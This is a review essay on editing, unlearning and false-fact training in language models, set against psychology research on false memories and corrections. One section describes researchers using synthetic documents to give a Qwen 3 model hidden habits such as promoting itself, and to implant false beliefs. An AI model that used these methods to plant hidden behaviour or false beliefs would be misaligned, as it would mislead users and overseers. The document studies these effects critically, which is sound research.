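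AlphaEdit's share of wanted answers was 79.4 per cent after the first round, 56.6 after the second and 56.8 after the third. The third round repeated the first round's edits to reinstate the correct answers, but the model scored 23 points lower than it had the first time. RLEdit went from 41.9 to 8.4 to 27.8 per cent, and UltraEdit from 37.3 to 8.0 to 34.2, although both started much lower than AlphaEdit. The researchers attribute the shortfall to residues of the conflicting edits, which they say permanently limit how much of the model's memory can be restored.

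Conflict is a plausible cause of the loss, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. By the third round the model had undergone 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit damages general ability as edits accumulate, both in this study and in Suresh and Hariharan's longer sequences. A comparison model whose second and third thousand edits were on unrelated facts would show how much of the loss comes from accumulated edits alone. "Permanently" is also too strong, because the experiment included only one attempt to restore each answer.

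The model edited with AlphaEdit chose the correct answer more often after the third round than after the first when the passage supported the original answer (13.5 per cent against 5.9), the correct answer (96.0 against 93.5) or Harding (60.8 against 53.6). It chose the correct answer less often with an unrelated passage or no passage. If re-editing had only weakened the correct answers, all five figures should have fallen.

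### "Is not" and "true or false"

An edited model can also choose the wrong answer because the edit ties the new answer to a name regardless of the rest of the sentence. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested for this by changing the question in two ways. In one example, the edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They gave the edited model the words "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", after which "English" would be wrong, and also asked it whether the statement that her mother tongue is English was true or false.

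They tested nine editing methods on two models and four datasets, with 2,000 edits for each dataset. These are the results for AlphaEdit in Llama 3:

| Dataset | Gives new answer after "is" | Gives new answer after "is not" | Calls the new fact true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 76.5% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 70.9% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 33.5% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 65.8% |

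On three of the datasets, a model edited to place the Danube's mouth in the Adriatic would often complete "The Danube does not flow into the" with "Adriatic". In the reverse experiment, after an edit containing "is not English", the model usually still answered "English" when the question used "is".

Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. In their view, editing methods take the easiest route to the wanted word and so use shortcuts that bypass meaning. A more ordinary mechanism would have much the same effect in the methods tested here. These methods change what the model retrieves at the last word of the subject, and the models process text from left to right. When the model reaches "Darrieux", it has not yet processed "is" or "is not", so the key is identical in both sentences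 and the edit inserts the same value. Only the later layers, which the edit does not change, can take the "not" into account.

Liu and colleagues' claim in their introduction that every method fails completely on every dataset is too broad. On Wiki-Counterfact, all nine methods in Llama 3 gave the new answer to between 4 and 8 per cent of negated questions, which is close to the ideal. The tables also contain no results for the unedited models. Those models may also handle sentences ending in "is not" badly, so it is hard to say how much of the failure is due to editing.

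The true-or-false results have a better baseline. The researchers left out facts that the model had already called true before the edit, so the 76.5 per cent on Multi-CounterFact represents real changes of verdict. AlphaEdit's figure on the same dataset was only 31.2 per cent in Qwen 2.5, although the model gave the new answer to 86.0 per cent of the direct questions. The test lacks Belli's second question. If the edited model also calls it true that Darrieux's mother tongue is Spanish, the edit may only have made it more likely to say "true".

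### The option missing from the model tests

Gu and colleagues test an edited model with a choice between the old answer and the new one, much as Loftus had people choose between two traffic signs, and their test has the flaw that McCloskey and Zaragoza found in hers. When a model edited with AlphaEdit picks the new answer, the test can't show whether the edit erased the old answer or only made it less likely than the new one. A score of 79.4 per cent could mean that the model has learned 59 per cent of the new answers and chooses at random on the rest, and the score would then be the same whether all the old answers had survived or none had.

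The flaw also affects how surface compliance can be interpreted. A model that picks the old answer may have stored both answers and assign the old one a higher probability. It may have learned to produce the new one only after a particular question. Or it may be picking letters more or less at random, which would give 50 per cent in a two-way choice, not far from RLEdit's 41.9 per cent.

The control would be a matched answer that appears in neither the model's old response nor the edit. For the Danube, edited from the Black Sea to the Adriatic, it might be the Baltic. The researchers would then offer the three possible pairs separately, and the different explanations predict different choices:

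| State of the edited model | Black Sea or Adriatic | Black Sea or Baltic | Adriatic or Baltic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer lost, new one learned | Adriatic | No preference | Adriatic |
| Both available, new one stronger | Adriatic | Black Sea | Adriatic |
| Both available, old one stronger | Black Sea | Black Sea | Adriatic |
| New answer unavailable in a choice | Black Sea | Black Sea | No preference |
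| Ability to choose damaged | No preference | No preference | No preference |

The existing test uses only the first pair. When the model picks the Adriatic, that test does not show whether the old answer is lost or is still there but losing to the new one. Researchers can tell the difference by having both the edited and the unedited model choose between the Black Sea and the Baltic. If the unedited model chooses the Black Sea 90 per cent of the time and the edited model still does, the old answer has survived the edit. If the edited model's figure drops towards 50 per cent, the old answer has become unavailable, at least to this question. Testing a copy of the model with the same number of edits to unrelated facts would show how much of any drop comes from general damage.

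The new answer and the control also need to be equally likely under the unedited model. The simplest way to ensure this is to swap them, editing one copy of the model towards the Adriatic and another towards the Baltic, then averaging the results. Psychologists do the same with hammers and wrenches, but they need a new group of people each time. Researchers can also record the probability the model gives each option, not just its choice. That would serve the purpose of Benzing's betting test and detect partial losses that a count of right answers would miss.

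Gu and colleagues already have most of the materials for this test. Every question in their dataset comes with a third plausible answer, such as Harding. They used it to write the contradicting passages and as the target of the second round of edits, but never as the control in a choice. After the first round, a choice between Aubert and Harding would be equivalent to the choice between hammer and wrench. Their whole choice test ran in under a minute on one graphics chip, so adding two more pairs would take very little computing time.

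Loftus and colleagues acknowledged in 1985 that nobody could rule out an intact memory that no test had reached, and even this control has the same limit. A model that shows no preference between the Black Sea and the Baltic might still produce the Black Sea in response to another question or after a little retraining. With a model, researchers can also look for the old answer in the weights and internal activity.

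## Tests of related facts and of behaviour after a change

If an edit makes a model say that the Danube flows into the Adriatic instead of the Black Sea, the model should also stop placing the Danube delta in Romania. It should still say that the river rises in the Black Forest and that the Rhine flows through Cologne. Asking the model to choose between the two seas doesn't test any of this, so researchers also check whether the edit changes the related answers that should change and preserves the answers that should stay the same. An edit can pass one of these checks and fail the other. For example, if an edit changed only the answer about the sea, unrelated facts would be preserved, but the model would still place the delta in Romania.

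### False beliefs about food

Studies of eating are among the clearest tests of consequences in people. From 2005, Daniel Bernstein, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues gave adults false feedback about their childhoods, for example that a particular food had once made them sick. Anyone who believes this has a reason to avoid the food, although nobody has told them to. According to *Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories*, people reported less interest in having hard-boiled eggs, dill pickles, strawberry ice cream, vodka or rum again after they came to believe or remember that it had made them sick. People who came to believe that they had loved asparagus as children reported a stronger liking for it.

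A reported preference is weak evidence, because someone who has guessed the purpose of the study can give the expected answer. What people eat is harder to explain this way. People who had accepted a story about spoiled peach yoghurt ate less peach yoghurt a week later, in a taste test that seemed unrelated. In 2008 Elke Geraerts and colleagues reported that people who had accepted a false suggestion that egg salad once made them ill ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches four months later.

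The systematic review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* reports that only a minority of people respond strongly to false feedback about food. The feedback raised people's confidence that a food had made them sick much less for chocolate chip cookies and strawberry ice cream than for egg salad. Suggestions about both loving and hating asparagus changed people's confidence substantially, although some researchers have proposed that the method works only for unappealing foods that people seldom eat.

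The review also notes that confidence rarely rose past the midpoint of the scale. Many participants therefore went from thinking the event did not happen to thinking it might have, which is less than a false belief and much less than a false memory. Comparing believers with everyone else is also a problem, because people who already somewhat dislike egg salad may accept the story more easily and would have eaten fewer sandwiches anyway.

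Even so, a mild doubt about a food seems to be enough to change what some people eat. Edited language models often have the reverse problem. They can state the new fact with near certainty but draw no conclusions from it.

### A new sibling for Prince

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "ripple effect" for the further changes that an edit implies. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, tests six kinds. In the paper's main example, an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

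| Test | Question after the edit | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | The answer becomes Prince |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | The answer now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The answer now includes Carminowe |
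| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | The answer now includes Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | The answer is still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The answer stays the same |

The team generated 4,000 edits from Wikidata, with about 19 to 27 questions for each. Half the edits used facts recently added to the database, a quarter used random facts and a quarter used facts about popular subjects. The researchers scored an edit only if the model gave the new fact afterwards, and only on questions for which it had given the relevant facts correctly before the edit. A low score therefore can't be due to a failed edit or to missing background facts.

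They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, a method that trains a second network to turn an ordinary training step into a more local change. Average accuracy was between 38 and 66 per cent, depending on the model, method and set of facts. The edits nearly always carried over to another name for the same person, with at least 86.8 per cent correct in every setting. Other consequences followed much less often. In GPT-2 XL, the three methods averaged between 14 and 39 per cent on logical generalisation and the two kinds of composition. Only 34 to 39 per cent of the answers about the subject's other properties, which should not have changed, were still correct.

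Cohen and colleagues then read 200 of the wrong answers that the seven-billion-weight LLaMA model gave after ROME edits. The model had kept its old answer in only 20.5 per cent of them. In 45 per cent it declined to answer, for example by calling the matter a mystery, and in the remaining 34.5 per cent it gave a wrong name or unrelated text. A surviving old answer therefore explains some of the failures to update related facts, but more often the edit had changed the answer without making it correct.

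Popular subjects were harder to edit consistently. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model passed 53.8 per cent of the logical tests for random subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. The researchers suggest that a well-known subject has more facts that need to change along with the edited one.

The best method put the new fact in the prompt, introduced by the words "Imagine that", and left the weights unchanged. In LLaMA it beat ROME by 29 points on average. The comparison slightly favours the prompt method, because "imagine" cues the model to reason from a premise, while an edited model gets no sign that anything has changed. Still, the result shows that the model could work out many of the new fact's consequences when the fact was in the prompt, but not when ROME had written it into the weights.

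A single average can hide how a method fails, so Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, scored the two halves of the problem separately. They edited GPT-J with five methods and used questions from RippleEdits:

| Method | Facts that should change and did | Facts that should stay fixed but changed |
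|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

AlphaEdit updated more of the facts that should change as a consequence of an edit than MEMIT did, but it also disturbed more of the facts that should have stayed the same. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to plan the edit, did best on both measures, so a method can improve on one without getting worse on the other. The right-hand column probably understates the damage, because only facts the model knew before the edit can count as disturbed, but the percentage is of all the facts tested, including those the model never knew.

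### When nobody can say what should follow

In RippleEdits, Prince's mother must stay the same after an edit gives him a sibling. But one of the logical rules Cohen and colleagues give as an example is that siblings have the same mother. If Carminowe is Prince's brother, then either Carminowe now has Prince's mother, or Prince now has Carminowe's, or they are half-brothers with different mothers and the rule doesn't apply. The edit doesn't determine which of these is true, so the benchmark's designers have to choose.

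Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this difficulty is common. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. After an edit that installs this fact, what probability should the model assign to Obama being American? The philosopher David Lewis proposed judging such cases by the possible world most similar to the actual one. That works well for some counterfactuals, but here it is unclear which world is most similar.

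The Danube edit has the same gap. A test can fairly mark "Romania" as the wrong country for the delta, but not "Italy" as right and "Croatia" as wrong, because the edit doesn't specify which way the river turns. It also doesn't specify whether Belgrade is still on the Danube.

Hase and colleagues describe several other reasons why a correct answer may not exist. Two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they began with different beliefs, and editing studies do not usually check what else a model believes. Many consequences are also only probable. Learning that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but even experts might disagree about how much. An edit also comes without a source or surrounding conversation. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London can reasonably doubt the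 speaker, and the participants in the food studies could doubt the feedback, but doubt counts as failure when an edit is tested.

To get round these problems, Hase and colleagues built a small world in which correct answers do exist. They generated simple sentences about 100,000 facts and made some properties depend on others. Where a person studied, for instance, affects what job they are likely to have. An ideal reasoner can then calculate the probability of each job:

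p(job | person) = Σ p(job | school) × p(school | person)

The sum runs over all the schools. Suppose, for example, that 70 per cent of people from one college become politicians, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. If an edit raises the probability that someone attended that college to 0.95, the probability that they are a politician should be 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.67.

The researchers trained a model with 83 million weights on these sentences, edited it with a small amount of further training, and compared its answers with the calculation. When an edit should also have changed another answer about the same person, the model gave the newly taught fact every time, but the answer that should have followed from it only 1 per cent of the time. For example, one edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood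 producer to politician, but the model did not give the new answer. It also failed to treat the statement it had just learned as true when the sentence ended in "is true".

The model was tiny, and even before the edits it handled words such as "not" and "or" inconsistently. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's edits had more of the right consequences in larger models, so we can't use the 1 per cent figure to predict how a current system would perform. Ambiguity about what should have followed from the edits can't explain the model's failures, though, because those consequences were well defined.

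### Memories that merge

People who learn something can also remember related things they never encountered. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott published the best-known demonstration, often called the word-list illusion, in 1995. People study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", which are all related to a missing word, "sleep". Many later recall "sleep" even though nobody suggested it to them, and they often say they remember it being on the list rather than just assuming it was. The listed words share a meaning, and someone who remembers that gist can reconstruct a list that includes "sleep".

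In a memory conjunction error, a person combines parts of things they encountered separately. Someone who has studied "toothpaste" and "heartache" may later claim to have seen "toothache". Both halves are familiar, but the person has lost track of which half went with which. The word-list illusion instead adds an item that fits the meaning of what someone learned.

An edited model can make a mistake that resembles a conjunction error. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained six small models on networks of invented facts, so that they knew exactly what each model had learned. The facts covered 200 entities and 50 relations, and each was a sentence of three made-up words. They then used ROME to connect a subject to a new object and checked the other facts.

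Only 17 to 57 per cent of the other facts about the edited subject survived, and the deeper models kept fewer than the shallower ones. In the worst case, the new object had become more likely than the right answer for 51 per cent of those facts. For example, a model edited to say that the Danube flows into the Adriatic might also name the Adriatic as the river's source. At least 99 per cent of facts about other subjects that used the same relation survived in every model.

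The result suggests that the usual test of specificity checks the wrong facts. It checks whether an edit to a fact about the Danube has changed facts about the Dnieper that share the same relation, but in these models the harm fell on the Danube's other properties. This is probably because the key at "the Danube" is the same whatever follows it in the question, which also explained why edited models ignore the word "not". AlphaEdit can't protect this key without blocking the edit, which may be why it disturbed so many neighbouring facts in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

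The size of the change explains only part of the pattern. Takahashi and colleagues calculated how strongly each edit altered the output of the edited layer. In their worst-affected model, the average was 5.9 for facts about the same subject and 4.7 for facts with the same relation. Although these averages are close, 17 per cent of the same-subject facts survived, compared with 99.8 per cent of the same-relation facts. The effect evidently also depends on how later layers process the change.

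In one of the two networks, a few entities had many connections and most had few, as in real knowledge. In that network, edits to well-connected subjects did more damage, which fits the trouble Cohen and colleagues had with popular subjects.

### Damage that falls with distance

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They began with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology that researchers use to test whether unlearning has worked. A language model assigned each question to a topic, which gave 584 starting topics. For each topic, a search program ranked the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles, and the language model wrote five questions about each article. After the team removed duplicates, 352,961 questions remained.

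They define the ripple effect as a curve rather than a single score:

R(x) = average of U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c) over all topics c at distance x

U is the share of questions a model answers correctly, θ is the original model and θ′ is the altered one. If the original gets 70 per cent right at some distance and the altered model gets 55 per cent, the curve's value at that distance is 15 percentage points.

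Distance here means how similar the search program rates two articles, and that rating can be misleading. For Agent Orange, the herbicide used in the Vietnam War, the nearest article is about an album of the same name, the second is about a food dye, and the seventh is about the colour orange. When people were asked which of two articles was closer to a topic, their answers matched the program's ranking in 85 to 97 per cent of cases if one article was near and the other far, but no more often than chance if both were far.

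The team applied the test to eight versions of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3, which other researchers had already put through eight unlearning methods. All eight versions lost the most accuracy close to the target, and nearly all recovered as distance grew. Accuracy returned smoothly with ELM but stayed low at every distance with TAR and GradDiff. A loss that hardly changes with distance looks more like general damage to the model than damage spreading from the target. Earlier evaluations had reported little harm from these methods because they used one broad test of knowledge, which averages results near the target with results far from it.

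Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the shape of the curve depends on the method, not the model. The ELM results support this well, with nearly identical curves in four model families. The researchers compared only one other method, RMU, across models, with just two to compare. The stopping point also matters, because RMU's accuracy kept falling as training went on, whereas ELM's dropped sharply and then partly recovered.

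The unlearned models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same or adjacent topics. The researchers take this to mean that unlearning suppresses particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. That may be right, but the new questions also cover different material. A question about how anthrax bacteria make their toxin is reduced to the topic "*Bacillus anthracis*", and a new question written from the article on that topic could be about almost any aspect of the bacterium. Some of the gap may therefore arise because the new questions test knowledge that nobody was trying to remove.

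### Predicting which facts will move

Similarity between two articles shows which subjects people write about in similar terms, but facts that seem unrelated can overlap inside a model. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, give the example of an edit to a political fact that changes an answer about music. Their method, CLaRE, is meant to identify overlapping facts before anyone makes the edit.

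It relies on the idea behind the matrix example, in which an edit disturbs another fact in proportion to the overlap between their keys. CLaRE runs the model on each fact and records the internal activity at the last word of the subject, in the last of the layers thought to hold facts. If h₁ and h₂ are the resulting lists of numbers for two facts, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

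score = h₁·h₂ / (|h₁| |h₂|)

An older method, GradSim, compares gradients instead. For each fact, it calculates how every weight in the model would have to change to make the answer more likely. If the changes for two facts are similar, editing one fact should affect the other. GradSim takes much more computation than CLaRE because it runs a calculation backwards through the network for each fact. CLaRE was 2.74 times as fast on average.

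To compare the two, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models, edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the probability of the other's answer changed. They then calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if a method puts the pairs in exactly the right order of disturbance and 0 if its order is no better than random. The ranges cover five editing methods:

| Model | GradSim | CLaRE |
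|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-J | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |

CLaRE is clearly the better predictor here, though the figures probably overstate how well both methods predict. Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of disturbance, and a mixture of large and small effects is easier to rank than a typical set, in which most are small. The measure also doesn't show whether a large change means that the edit has damaged an unrelated answer or correctly updated a related one.

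Huang and colleagues' results help separate those cases. Facts that should have stayed the same changed more often the closer their keys were to the edited fact's key. For facts that should have changed, results were best when the keys were moderately close, and could be worse when the keys were very close and the two facts needed different new answers. These are correlations across naturally occurring facts, so some other property of facts with close keys could be responsible.

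Human false recognition also has a similarity gradient, although Baser and colleagues do not draw the comparison. People falsely remember a missing word more often when the words on the list bring it to mind more readily. After studying "bed" and "tired", they will accept "sleep" but hardly ever "piano". In both people and models, the errors cluster around what was just learned or changed, as one would expect if both store related things in overlapping form.

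The word-list illusion in people adds a plausible item and leaves the real ones largely intact, whereas the ripples in these model experiments mostly replace or weaken correct answers. Psychologists also predict the human errors from word associations collected from other people, so their gradient is more like RippleBench's than CLaRE's. CLaRE measures overlap directly in the model, but nobody can measure the overlap between "bed" and "sleep" directly in a participant's brain.

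### How implanted claims affect neighbouring beliefs

SDF trains a model on documents that mention a claim's consequences, so its effects might spread further than ROME's. Models trained this way use their implanted claims in practical tasks, as their answers about bakeries and ovens showed. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* looks for the spread inside the model instead. Its author trained Llama models with three and eight billion weights on one of three false claims: wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, or that the results of arithmetic depend on location. A probe trained on simple statements about Spanish words then scored other statements from 0 for false to 1 for true.

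For each claim there were 20 statements that it should make more likely, together with their negations. These are the averages for the larger model, before and after training:

| Implanted claim | The claim itself | Statements it should make likelier | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
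| Arithmetic | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

Training made all three claims more believable to the larger model, but it clearly changed the believability of related statements only for the arithmetic claim. In the smaller model, related statements changed for all three claims, but unrelated statements that should have stayed the same also shifted more than they did in the larger model.

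Some of the supposed consequences were weakly implied. One statement was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025, which a new dwarf planet makes only slightly more likely. A model may have been sensible not to change its view of school curricula.

The study also tested 40 plainly true or false statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China and that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. In the untrained larger model, the true statements averaged 0.90 and the false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. Training on the false claims narrowed the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on conversations about booking flights or on ordinary chats with an assistant left it at 0.88 or 0.89. The author concludes that exposure to false facts makes truth and falsehood harder to tell apart inside the model.

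But another control, training on mathematics problems with no implanted falsehood, narrowed the gap to 0.75, about as much as the false claims did. The effect therefore does not require falsehood, and a change of subject matter or style may be enough. Fitting a new probe after training did not remove the drop, so an outdated probe does not explain it. A fairer control would be synthetic documents of the same kind about true claims. It would also help to know why the gap narrowed mainly through lower scores for truths in the larger model and mainly through higher scores for falsehoods in the smaller one.

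### Telling real things from invented ones

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence, in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, that SDF can affect a model's general sense of what is real. They asked models to complete sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional". Some names belonged to real things, such as penicillin, and others came from well-known fiction. The rest, like tavoxidine, were names the researchers had invented, which appeared in none of the training documents.

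Nutter and colleagues used SDF to give a Qwen 3 model with 14 billion weights hidden habits, such as promoting itself, by training it on documents about a model that behaved in that way. Before this training, the model gave the Tyrell Corporation, from *Blade Runner*, a 3 per cent chance of being real, and Harry Potter 1 per cent. Afterwards, it gave them 53 and 55 per cent. The researchers call this change reality drift.

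Nutter and colleagues suspected that the timing of the training was the cause. Developers first train a model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Researchers usually apply SDF to the finished assistant. Nutter and colleagues instead trained the model from before post-training on the documents, recorded how its weights changed and added that change to the finished assistant, a procedure they call grafting. They also had each model choose between pairs of items from a set of 500, and scored the firmness of its preferences from 0 (effectively random) to 100 (completely consistent).

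| Version of Qwen 3 | Belief in what the documents taught | Gap between real and made-up things | Firmness of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, hidden habits | 25.1 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| SDF on the assistant, hidden habits | 95.1 | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| Grafted, hidden habits | 98.1 | 69.7 | 44.5 |
| Untrained, false facts | 9.8 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| SDF on the assistant, false facts | 92.8 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
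| Grafted, false facts | 81.8 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Plain false facts caused much less drift than hidden habits did. Synthetic documents often invent companies, people and AI models, and a model that learns to accept many such names may generalise and start accepting others. Preferences drifted badly in both cases, although the documents for the false facts were unrelated to them.

In another experiment, the team trained an early version of Qwen 3 on the documents before post-training it. The model's belief in made-up things ended up just five points higher than a comparison model's. A model can therefore learn what the documents teach without becoming much worse at telling what is real. However, the post-training was far smaller than a commercial developer's, and this model showed the implanted habit less strongly than the others did.

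Placing a fixed marker at the top of every synthetic document also helped. In the models with hidden habits, it cut the average belief in made-up things from 58.8 to 27.7 per cent, but it also weakened the habits. Slocum and colleagues used such a marker, which may have reduced the drift in their models.

Nutter and colleagues' probes and the models' answers both showed real and made-up things drawing closer together, but in different ways. In the answers, made-up things came to seem real. In Qwen 3, the probes' readings fell from 76 to 60 per cent for real things and rose only a little for made-up ones. The larger Llama model in the study of false claims changed in a similar way. Tests based on answers and tests based on internal activity may not measure quite the same thing.

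This drift has no obvious human counterpart. People sometimes confuse what they imagined with what they saw, but nothing in the food studies suggests that accepting a false story about egg salad makes them more likely to believe that fictional places such as Hogwarts are real. Psychologists have had little reason to check, so the difference between people and models may be smaller than it looks.

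Sutradhar and Roger repeated the test on a smaller Qwen model, with 24 real things and 24 fictional ones of each kind. Ordinary SDF on a single false fact again reduced the model's ability to tell real things from fictional ones, while their single model trained on many claims given in the prompt kept most of that ability. None of the trained models did noticeably worse than the original on three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, so those tests alone would not have revealed the loss.

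## Experiments on warnings and corrections

Someone who reads that the Danube flows into the Adriatic may learn in the next line, or a week later, that this is false. Ideally, the correction would leave them no more inclined to believe the claim than before they read it. People often come fairly close to this, though traces of a false claim can still influence their reasoning. Language models also come fairly close when the claim and the warning are both in the prompt. But a model trained on the same text can learn the claim almost as well as if the warning were missing.

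### A fire in a stationery warehouse

The continued influence effect is the tendency to go on using information after learning that it is wrong. Its best-known demonstration uses a story about a warehouse fire, which Johnson and Seifert adapted from a 1988 study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. Their *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994) reports five experiments on the effect. Their earlier conference paper, *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), describes one version in detail.

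Sixty-four students read 13 short messages about the fire, one to a page, without turning back. In the fourth message, a fire captain suggested that a short circuit in a storage closet had started it. The fifth mentioned reports of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders in the closet. For some students, the next message was a correction from the police, who had found that the closet was empty before the fire. Others read this correction near the end. Further messages described oily smoke, intense heat, explosions and toxic fumes. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

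The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on another task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions asked for facts from the messages. Another ten required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The last two asked whether the students had noticed any corrections.

More than 90 per cent of the students in each corrected group remembered the correction. Yet students corrected late still gave an average of 3.5 answers consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas, and those corrected immediately gave 4.0, compared with 1.3 in the control group. Leaving out the few who had forgotten the correction did not change the pattern.

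The students who received the immediate correction learned that the closet was empty before they read about the oily smoke, the explosions or the toxic fumes. They must therefore have drawn most of their conclusions about the paint after learning that there wasn't any, so a failure to revise earlier conclusions can't be the whole explanation.

Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, then tested whether a correction works better when it supplies another cause. They divided 81 students into four groups, two of which read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums in the storage hall.

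| What the messages contained | Answers in line with paint and gas | Answers in line with arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then the empty closet | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then the empty closet and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Closet empty from the start, signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

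The plain correction made almost no difference. Adding the signs of arson removed about three-quarters of the influence that remained. (The last group scored above zero because the researchers also counted answers about general carelessness.)

Some of that benefit may come from the questions, because most of them invite a single explanation and a student who answers "arson" has less reason to bring up paint. In the last column, students who had read about the rags still mentioned the paint and gas almost as often as those who had not. This suggests that the other cause changed how people explained the fire more than it removed the paint from their memory.

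### Why a denial can do so little

Johnson and Seifert explain the effect by a gap in the person's account of events. Without the paint and gas, nothing in the story explains the smoke, heat and explosions, so people fall back on them. In another experiment, some students read instead that a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Four-fifths of them remembered this, but they averaged only 1.13 answers involving such materials, compared with about three and a half for students who had read that the materials were in the closet. Having the materials in mind was not enough for people to use them in their answers unless they could also explain the fire.

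A competing explanation is that people fail to retrieve the correction when they need it. In an experiment that Jacoby (1989) describes, people read a list of names, including Sebastian Weisdorf, knowing that nobody on the list was famous. Immediately afterwards they could easily reject those names. A day later they were more likely to judge the names famous than if they had never read them, because the names still seemed familiar but people no longer remembered why.

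Most of the warehouse students remembered the correction, which seems to be evidence against failed retrieval. But they may have remembered it only because they were asked about corrections at the end, so this doesn't show that they were thinking of it when they explained the explosions.

The two explanations are compatible. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* describes a theory in which old and corrected information become active together and compete. Another cause could then both fill the gap and compete with the paint more strongly than the empty closet does.

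The warehouse story also makes corrections look weaker than they usually are. In experiments of this kind, simple retractions typically halve the references to the misinformation. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that corrected misinformation still had a very small influence on average. The correlation was 0.05 in size, which accounts for 0.25% of the variation between people, and was barely statistically significant.

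Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, or when time had passed before the correction. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the original error. Advance warnings also help, but Ecker (2010) found that even explicit warnings reduce the continued influence of misinformation without eliminating it.

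Researchers still disagree about whether corrections work on some subjects, including science. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend their finding that attempts to correct false claims about science are, on average, unsuccessful. Their critics, as the title indicates, argue that such corrections are effective.

### Repeating a claim while labelling it false

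A correction usually has to repeat the claim, which could make the claim more believable. People tend to judge a statement truer when they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In a typical study, people read trivia they are unlikely to know, then rate how true those statements are, mixed with new ones. Repetition had a small effect, raising the ratings by 0.37 standard deviations after adjustment for publication bias.

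Ye and colleagues also compared studies in which people received a sign of whether each statement was true when they first met it:

| Sign at first exposure | Effect of repetition, in standard deviations | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.43 | 287 |
| Statement is true | +0.70 | 33 |
| Statement is false, all kinds of sign | −0.18 | 40 |
| A label such as "false" | +0.04 | 5 |
| A qualifier such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
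| An unreliable source | −0.73 | 16 |
| Feedback after all the statements | −1.12 | 7 |

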